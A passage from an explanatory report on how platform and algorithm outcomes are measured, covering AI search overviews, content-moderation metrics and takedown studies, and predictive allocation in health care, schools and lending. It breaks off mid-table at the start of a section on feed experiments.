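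Reddit may be a special case, since it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and overviews cite it unusually often. When Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google, the experience-based communities lost their advantage in comments, and their advantage in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%. Although comments had risen, Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on new posts, which start discussions.

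Evidence about how much professional publishers produce still comes mostly from individual cases. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%, and Stereogum, a music publication that blamed AI Overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue. Such cases can't show how much publishing has declined across the web.

Publishers also can't easily protect themselves on their own. Stronach reports in *Study* that Google plans to test controls in Britain that let sites keep their content out of overviews, and then to offer them worldwide. But Agarwal and Sen point out that a site that opts out won't necessarily regain its visitors, because Google can still put a summary of other sites' pages above its link.

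## Content moderation: accuracy, precision and what they leave out

Several of the obvious measures of content moderation are misleading because rule-breaking posts are rare. Moderation still looks easier to score than a feed or a search engine, because the platform has written rules and a post either breaks them or doesn't.

### Rare violations

Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 posts break the rules. A classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

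| | Break the rules | Follow the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier's accuracy is 99.5%, but only 15% of the posts it flags are violations. A platform that removed every flagged post would delete more than five harmless posts for each harmful one. A classifier that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%. To reach 90% precision while still catching 900 violations, the classifier could wrongly flag only 100 harmless posts, which is 0.01% of all harmless posts instead of the current 0.5%.

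For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted within 24 hours in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy. None of the classifiers tested combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5.1, a language model since superseded, had high recall but very low precision. The other classifiers often mistook rude tweets for hateful ones or flagged tweets that only quoted hateful remarks.

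The classifiers were more useful for deciding what human reviewers should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Reviewers reading only those tweets would find one hateful tweet in about every 22, compared with one in every 345 if they picked tweets at random.

### The figures that platforms publish

For each type of violation, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, how much content Meta acted on, what share of that content it found before a user reported it, how much users appealed, and how much Meta restored.

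*Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reports that Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%. This rate is the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before users reported it, so it leaves out hate speech that stayed up. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. Both figures can be true. If a platform removes 50 of 1,000 hateful posts and finds 49 of them itself, its proactive rate is 98% while 950 posts stay up. It can raise the rate further by catching more easy cases or by ignoring users' reports. Rosen, who was Facebook's vice president of integrity, acknowledged that the rate doesn't show what the company misses, and argued that prevalence was the most important measure.

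Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling views and having reviewers label the content. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view, so prevalence reflects what people see. It also captures several kinds of failure, including late removals, wrong decisions and posts nobody detected.

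Measuring prevalence takes many labelled views when violations are rare. Rosen put hate speech at about 0.05% of views, so a random sample of 10,000 views would contain only about five examples. Estimating the figure to within 10% of its true value would take about 770,000 labelled views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it.

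Prevalence can also fall without users seeing any less harm. Suppose a site has 10 million views a day, of which 3,000 go to insults and 2,000 to threats, for a prevalence of 0.05%. If the site drops its rule against insults, prevalence falls to 0.02% even though people see the same posts. If it keeps the rule but doubles total views by adding harmless videos, prevalence falls to 0.025%. Prevalence is also an average across all views, so it doesn't measure how the abuse is distributed, and most of it may reach a small group of targets.

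Prevalence also doesn't measure severity. *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?* (Schultz, 2018) defines the total impact of bad content as views multiplied by harm per view. Facebook could count the views, but Schultz, its head of analytics, wrote that it couldn't compare the harms numerically. His example is a naked image, which does more harm if a man posts it to take revenge on a former partner. Facebook's reviewers would deal with the revenge post sooner, but a view counts the same toward prevalence in either case.

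The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of mistakes because many people never appeal. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 200 of the removals, and reviewers restore 100 posts. If the platform makes appealing so tedious that users appeal only 50 removals, and reviewers restore 25 posts, successful appeals fall by three-quarters even though the number of mistakes hasn't changed. Reviewers may also repeat the original error. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI.

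### Removal after most people have looked

Schultz argued against publishing how long Facebook takes to remove posts, because a post seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in 30 minutes. That is a good reason to measure views rather than removal time. But delay still matters a great deal, because people see most posts soon after publication.

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric called prevented dissemination, which is the percentage of a post's predicted engagement, had it stayed up, that its removal prevented. If a post is predicted to receive 1,000 reactions and comments but is removed after 750, the removal prevented 25%.

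*Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (Northeastern University, 2025) describes a study that followed 2.6 million Facebook posts from news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian during the summer of 2023. A typical post drew half of its engagement within three hours, and the top 1% of English posts accounted for 58% of all engagement. Removals prevented only 24–30% of the removed posts' predicted engagement. Most of the removed posts were some form of spam, so the figure may differ for hate speech. The researchers checked English pages only every six hours, so they probably missed some posts that Facebook removed almost at once.

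Because attention is so unevenly distributed, a platform can catch nearly all bad posts and still prevent little harm. For example, if 990 rule-breaking posts would get 10 views each and another ten would get 10,000 each, removing only the 990 before anyone sees them gives a recall of 99% but prevents about 9% of the views.

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a European Union database in which platforms record their removals. Posts that the platforms classed as illegal in 2024 stayed online for an estimated average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. About 92% of YouTube's cases were copyright violations. YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days, close to TikTok's 10.

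The researchers then simulated how posts spread among about 10,000 accounts linked as on Twitter. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the spread of illegal posts by about 95–100%. With an average delay of one day, removal cut views by only about 60%, and with delays beyond 46 days, it had almost no effect on the amount of illegal content in people's feeds. Nine hours is probably too long for Facebook. With that average delay, 72% of illegal posts in the model are still up after three hours, by which time a typical post in Edelson and colleagues' data had received half its engagement.

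A platform can appear much faster if it measures delay from the first report. Most platforms report a median response of less than 24 hours after someone notifies them. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone has detected or reported the post, so a deadline that starts with a report would not shorten that part.

### Severity and language

Tonneau and colleagues rechecked the tweets in their dataset five months later and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Twitter's account suspensions had removed 8.6%, and users may have deleted some of the other missing tweets themselves. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hateful tweets, the difference was between 0.2 and 2.8 points, depending on the statistical model.

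Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and hateful tweets with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear. Because hateful tweets are rare, the comparison between violent and other hateful tweets could detect only large differences. The five months studied included Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, although the researchers attribute most of their findings to the earlier management.

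The researchers also simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement, and human moderators review them from the top. With the number of moderators the company later reported, this system prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators could achieve a large reduction in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because the classifiers performed worse in Arabic. A single global figure for precision or prevalence would hide these differences.

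Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because detecting it is technically impossible.

### Germany's law and attacks on refugees

Few studies have tested whether moderation affects life offline. The best evidence comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), under which large platforms faced fines of up to €50 million from January 2018 if they failed to remove illegal content promptly. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared people and places that had been exposed to different amounts of online hate before the law.

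The Twitter analysis covered tweets about refugees and used a program that scores how offensive readers would find a text. Among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law, toxicity fell by 19% (0.33 SD) relative to other users. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), it fell by about 5%. The data contained only tweets that were still online, so the fall combines the removal of hateful tweets with any change in what people wrote.

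To measure offline effects, the researchers used records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents. After the law took effect, the reduction in incidents was 1% larger in municipalities with one standard deviation more AfD Facebook followers per head. Before the law, incidents had followed similar trends in municipalities with many and few followers, which makes it less likely that the reduction was due only to the end of the refugee crisis.

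The one percent effect is small, and it measures a difference between places, not the law's total effect on the country. To estimate the total effect, the researchers compared Germany with a combination of 21 other countries, weighted to match Germany's earlier hate-crime record. They estimated that the law prevented roughly 250 hate crimes a year. This estimate is less reliable than the local one because it depends on countries recording hate crimes consistently over time.

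The law doesn't seem to have made people more sympathetic to refugees. Surveys that followed the same people over time found no improvement in attitudes among social media users compared with non-users. But the law reduced attacks by several people twice as much as attacks by one person, which suggests that it made attacks harder to organise online. A platform that tracked only its users' opinions would have missed this benefit.

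Tonneau and colleagues found that in 2022 hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages, even though the law was still in force. This fits poorly with the earlier results but doesn't refute them, because the law may have worked mainly by discouraging people from posting, or its effect may have faded after the first years.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that German users talked less about controversial politics, and the platforms covered by the law gained about 8% more users than expected without it. But the researchers acknowledge that any harm to free speech is hard to measure. A platform that is fined for leaving illegal posts up but not for removing lawful ones has a reason to delete doubtful posts. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law over concerns about freedom of expression.

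Truong and colleagues reproduce figures from The Future of Free Speech, a research centre, on comments deleted from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal. The figures include comments that users deleted themselves, and a legal comment can still break a site's rules, so they don't measure how often platforms removed comments wrongly.

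### Where banned communities go

When a platform bans a community, the hate posted there disappears from its prevalence figures, whether its members have stopped or gone elsewhere. Reddit banned several of its communities in 2015. Users who stayed on Reddit then posted much less hate speech, according to earlier research summarised by Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*

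Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites: r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blame their looks for their lack of a partner. They compared 120 days on Reddit with 120 days on the new site. The number of people posting fell from 80,002 to 38,510 in the Trump community and from 18,088 to 2,270 in the incel community.

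Total posts changed much less because the most active members were the most likely to move. Posts fell by about 10% in the Trump community and rose by about 15% in the incel community, although the researchers' statistical models, which focus on the time of the move, show a drop in both. Members of the Trump community also became more toxic and more hostile toward groups such as Democrats. The researchers found few significant changes in the incel community's language.

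Migration can affect people who had nothing to do with the ban. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examines Voat, a loosely moderated imitation of Reddit, through four waves of Reddit bans. Toxicity doubled in Voat's communities for general subjects such as gaming and funny pictures. Few newcomers became central members, so they seem to have changed these communities through sheer numbers. But the study identified newcomers by when they arrived, so some may not have come from banned communities.

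*No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites research finding that people banned from Twitter and Reddit were more toxic after moving to Gab, a lightly moderated site, and that about half of Voat's QAnon conspiracy theorists moved to another site when Voat closed.

Bans can still be useful despite these findings. The matching general-interest communities on Reddit were about 158 times as active as Voat's, so the hostility on Voat reached far fewer people. But a smaller, angrier group may still be more dangerous offline, and neither Reddit's figures nor a count of toxic posts elsewhere is enough to determine whether it is.

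### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It would keep searching for illegal and very harmful content but rely more on users' reports for lesser violations. It also required more confidence before removing a post, loosened its rules on hate speech, and began replacing fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and rate.

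According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that it had cut them by more than 75% by the summer.

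A platform can make fewer moderation mistakes without becoming more accurate, simply by removing fewer posts. If 15% of removals are wrong, a platform that removes 10 million posts makes 1.5 million mistakes, while one that removes 5 million makes 750,000. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that some kinds of removal had fallen by as much as 50%, so removing less could explain much of the initial fall in mistakes.

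Precision is more informative here because removing fewer posts doesn't in itself improve it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one removal in 11 or 12 was still wrong. That looks better than the 80–90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, though Meta may have calculated the two differently.

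Meta also notes that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of just 100 billion is 100 million. The percentage sounds reassuring for the same reason that accuracy did in the opening example.

Meta found that prevalence stayed roughly constant for most types of violation. The main exception was violent and graphic content, whose share of Facebook views roughly tripled in 18 months.

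| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Second quarter, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

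Meta attributed a further rise in the second quarter of 2025 directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, so the new policy did have a harmful effect in that category. But the size of that effect can't be determined from the figures, because Meta changed its labelling and detection while the news was also changing. An outside analyst would need a holdout to separate these effects.

The stable figures are also hard to interpret. Once Meta permits a type of insult, views of it no longer count as violations, so prevalence can stay the same while people see more of what the old rules prohibited. Changes in labelling can also make prevalence appear to rise. Meta said one such rise, in nudity on Instagram, reflected better measurement and not an increase in views.

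Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would start using AI to help measure prevalence as well as to enforce its rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that in early tests, AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. These gains are real if the labels are right. But if similar models remove posts and label the samples used to measure prevalence, they may miss the same posts in both tasks, which would make the prevalence figure too low.

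### Too much removal or too little

Critics of moderation can point to Meta's own figures, because a company that wrongly removes even one post in ten silences many people who did nothing wrong. In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, Alkiviadou (2025) criticizes European law for making platforms liable for their users' hate speech. Alkiviadou works at The Future of Free Speech, which collected the figures on vanished comments. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) support moderation but agree that removing posts may distort debate. They want clear, narrow rules grounded in existing law, and suggest that platforms could use language models to soften hateful wording instead of deleting posts.

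Others think Meta now removes too little. In its first report after the change, Meta emphasised that mistakes had halved, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* emphasised the increases in the same report. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a June 2026 report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, said hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's figures, because the group counted comments rather than views, and Meta had changed what it counts as a violation.

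Even under the looser rules, Meta leaves up some posts that it should remove. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, ordered Meta to remove a deepfake video because it contained hate speech against refugees.

A platform can remove many harmless posts and miss many harmful ones at the same time, so the two complaints are compatible. Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Tonneau and colleagues argue that platforms could reduce both by using AI to find likely violations and having trained people make the decisions, with several independent reviews of each post. That would cost more than automatic removal, and a platform that published only its proactive rate would show little of the improvement.

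## Allocation: accurate predictions that do not help

Many hospitals, schools and banks ration help or credit with software that predicts what will happen to each person. Acting on even accurate predictions may not improve the outcome, and in some cases makes it worse.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who needs them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used software product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of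 scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Comparing predicted with actual costs would have shown little racial bias. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

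Costs depend on whether people get care as well as whether they need it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care costs $1,801 less a year on average than White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including the difficulty of reaching a clinic, distrust of the health system, and bias among doctors. Software that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if it ignores race, as this software did.

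To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients nearest the cutoff were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Removing the gap completely would require this change, which software that ignores race probably couldn't achieve. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the outcome a model learns to predict.

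| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the top group. The three models differed much less in accuracy, so a developer comparing only accuracy could easily have overlooked the effect on who got help. The study didn't measure whether a different selection would have made patients healthier. Concluding that it would requires assuming, as health systems do, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

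### Accurate warnings with uncertain benefits

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System. It used more than 40 pieces of information about each middle-school pupil, including test scores and family income, to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk, and the department recommended that schools attend to the high-risk pupils first.

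Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of the high-risk ones. The system's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, was 0.80. A randomly chosen pupil who graduated on time therefore had an 80% chance of having a better score than a randomly chosen pupil who didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

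The researchers tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the fixed score where the label changes from moderate to high. These pupils are almost the same apart from the label. Among 1,888 of them, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could be large or zero. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far below the threshold, who were at the greatest risk.

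Randomised trials of similar systems have been discouraging too. In one, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that Wisconsin's schools lacked the guidance and resources to help pupils effectively after a warning. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. The state's data therefore don't show whether the flagged pupils got good help, poor help or none.

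The researchers also argue that finding the pupils at risk was never the main difficulty. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. To test how much the individual data added, they trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Each model then ranked pupils by risk. Among the 11% ranked most at risk, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model.

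In a year group of 65,000 pupils, each model's list would have about 7,150 names. The full model's list would include about 2,790 pupils who wouldn't otherwise graduate on time, compared with about 2,290 on the school-level list. But if help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, either list leads to about 360 more graduates. The extra accuracy is valuable only if the pupils at higher risk also benefit more from help, and the researchers found no evidence that they do. The pupils on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better.

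This result is a calculation, and nobody has tested it by running the school-level scheme. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places with very different social geography, such as New York City. But targeting schools rather than individual pupils also allows other kinds of help, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable".

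The system's good overall AUC also hid a ranking problem. Among groups of pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the system predicted about a 35% chance of graduating for White pupils and about 60% for other pupils. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were equally at risk.

### More places or better predictions

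An agency with extra money can improve its predictions, help more people, or make the help more effective. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) derives conditions under which improving predictions is worth more or less than helping more people.

Suppose a school district has 200 tutoring places, 40% of which go to pupils who would otherwise drop out. If tutoring keeps one in five of those pupils in school, it prevents 200 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 16 dropouts. If tutoring didn't work, it would prevent none, however accurate the predictions were.

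Adding 20 equally well-targeted places would prevent 1.6 more dropouts in the district. Better software that raised the share of well-placed pupils from 40% to 42% would prevent 0.8 more. The ratio of these gains, called the "prediction-access ratio", is 2, so the district should buy the places unless they cost more than twice as much as the software. A researcher who has applied the ratio to unemployment told AIhub that it compares small improvements because institutions rarely rebuild their systems from scratch.

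Better prediction also helps less when need is concentrated in a few places. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare individual predictions with simpler methods that use only averages for units such as schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods.

Suppose two schools with 500 pupils each share 100 tutoring places, and individual predictions would direct half of the places to future dropouts. If 40% of pupils drop out at one school and 2% at the other, giving all the places to random pupils at the first school would reach 40 future dropouts. Individual predictions would reach 50, a gain of 10. If the dropout rate is 21% at both schools, random selection would reach only 21, so the gain from individual predictions would be 29. Both cases have 210 dropouts in total, but the gain is nearly three times as large when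 the schools have equal dropout rates.

### Predictions that harm patients and stay accurate

Acting on a prediction can also help to make it come true, as with the bank in the earlier discussion of performative prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit.

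Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy doesn't extend the lives of those with slow-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing (100 patients) | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing (100 patients) | 40 | 20 |
| All patients | 100 | 80 |

The new policy leads to 20 more deaths within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown. If the hospital monitored only the AUC, it would see an apparent improvement and have no reason to end the policy.

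A useful model can appear to get worse in the same way. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. If doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks from 30 to 20, the two groups become harder to tell apart, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.60. A hospital might then withdraw the model even though it was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

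Another common check is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival do survive. The cancer model would fail this check, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. But the heart-attack model would fail too, since it predicts a risk of 30% for patients whose risk is now 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed any patient's expected outcome. Either doctors didn't change treatment, or they changed it only where treatment makes no difference to the expected outcome.

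In these examples, the hospital could tell harm from benefit by counting deaths and heart attacks, but in practice new drugs or a change in the mix of patients could also affect those counts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomised trials in which some doctors or clinics have access to the model and others don't. They also recommend models that estimate how much each patient would benefit from treatment. These models need either large, detailed trials or records complete enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

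The evidence for these harmful prophecies comes from proofs and simulations, not patient data. The proofs cover a simple case with two groups of patients, in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. But doctors do sometimes use predictions to decide whom not to treat. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile, though the paper doesn't show that the score has harmed anyone.

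### Loans that lower credit scores

Some allocations help people at first and hurt them later. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) credits Liu and colleagues (2018) with showing that a rule meant to treat groups fairly at one point in time can harm a group's long-term outcomes. This can happen in lending because defaulting on a loan lowers the borrower's credit score.

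Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a bank lends to 100 members of a group and 80 repay, the group gains 80 × 50 − 20 × 100 = 2,000 points. Now suppose a regulator requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from every group. To meet the target, the bank lends to 100 more people in this group, of whom 50 repay. These borrowers lose 2,500 points in total. The group now has twice as many loans, but it has lost 500 points overall, and its members will find it harder to borrow next time.

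The same harm can occur without a fairness rule. If the bank earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $450 on each default, it breaks even when 60% of borrowers repay. It can profit from lending to borrowers with a 60–67% chance of repaying, even though their scores fall on average. If a default lowered scores by less, the extra loans could help the group. Credit scores are only a proxy for people's welfare, and a loan that pays for training or a car may be worth a lower score. Approval rates don't measure the change in scores or what people do with the money.

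Even a rule that gives equally qualified people the same chance every time can lead to lasting inequality. Pokharel and colleagues model two groups of equal size that compete for college places. Winning places makes a group's next generation more likely to be well qualified. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, with 600 well qualified in the first and 400 in the second, and there are 600 places. A fair rule gives each well-qualified person a 60% chance of a place, so it admits 360 people from the first group and 240 from the second.

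If the groups are otherwise alike, gaps like this arise by chance and eventually fade, though this can take a long time. But if members of the group that is ahead also get a slight boost, for example from better contacts, a chance gap can become permanent. The model is deliberately simple, and the researchers haven't estimated how large the boost is in real life.

### Schools that gain by neglecting weak pupils

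Software that helps families choose a school can be accurate and popular while giving schools a reason to neglect some pupils. This kind of software uses the results of past pupils to predict how a child would do at each school. Families then rank the schools, and a central system assigns the places. In 2008, developers tried out one such program, SmartChoice, with a group of families in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. Ionescu and colleagues report that most parents surveyed were very satisfied with the support.

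Schools influence the results the software learns from. Suppose weak pupils average 55 at school A, which gives them extra tutoring, and 52 at school B. School A wants to save money and have fewer weak pupils, so it stops the tutoring, and their average falls to 48. The software then correctly predicts that next year's weak pupils will do better at school B, and more of them go there. School A's current weak pupils lose 7 points, and the later ones who choose school B score 3 points less than they would have at school A with tutoring.

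Measuring the accuracy of the predictions or the parents' satisfaction wouldn't reveal this problem, because the software correctly predicts that weak pupils do badly at school A, and parents are glad to know. An assignment system like the one Boston adopted in 2005, in which families can't gain by misreporting their preferences, wouldn't solve it either, because the families in this example are already honest. The schools are the ones acting strategically, and they do so before the families choose.

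This result comes from an economic model in which schools can provably gain by withholding support. Ionescu and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether real schools would discover and use the strategy. Teachers may refuse to neglect pupils, and a school may lose more from its poor results than it saves on tutoring. Ionescu and colleagues add that software for assigning refugees to places could be manipulated in the same way.

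### The case for prediction

The usual alternative to software is human judgment, which can also be wrong. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could look at patients' records and overrule the scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

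People may do better in other settings. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work in which human experts made more rounded and equitable judgments than crude proxies did. But the hospital's experience suggests that a doctor's review may not make up for a bad label.

Correcting the label worked much better. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the same kinds of input data and the same training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This shows that the new scores reflected illness more fairly, but not that patients became healthier.

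Correcting a label in a manufacturer's software is easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors, because one correction reaches every hospital that uses the software. But the correction only helps if people act on the new scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument that building social preferences into predictions can backfire, because officials who disagree with those preferences may ignore the predictions.

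Individual predictions can also find people whom simpler rules miss. In Wisconsin, the school-level model left 10% of pupils off its high-risk list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating on time. Many of them were probably struggling at schools where most pupils did well. Perdomo and colleagues think staff at those schools are more likely to have time for them, but didn't test whether these pupils got help.

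## What happens to users' politics and well-being when the feed changes

The audit of Twitter's ranking measured only immediate reactions. Researchers have looked for lasting effects on politics and well-being by changing people's feeds for weeks or months, or paying them to leave a platform, and then surveying them. These experiments have mostly had large effects on what people see but small or undetectable effects on what they believe and how they feel.

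Many of the surveys measure affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Someone who rates their own party 80 out of 100 for warmth and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 points.

### Three changes to Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics test changes to the feeds of consenting users. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication. But Meta helped shape the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

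Three of the experiments changed the feed for about three months.

| Change to the feed | Time spent on Facebook | What people saw on Facebook | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
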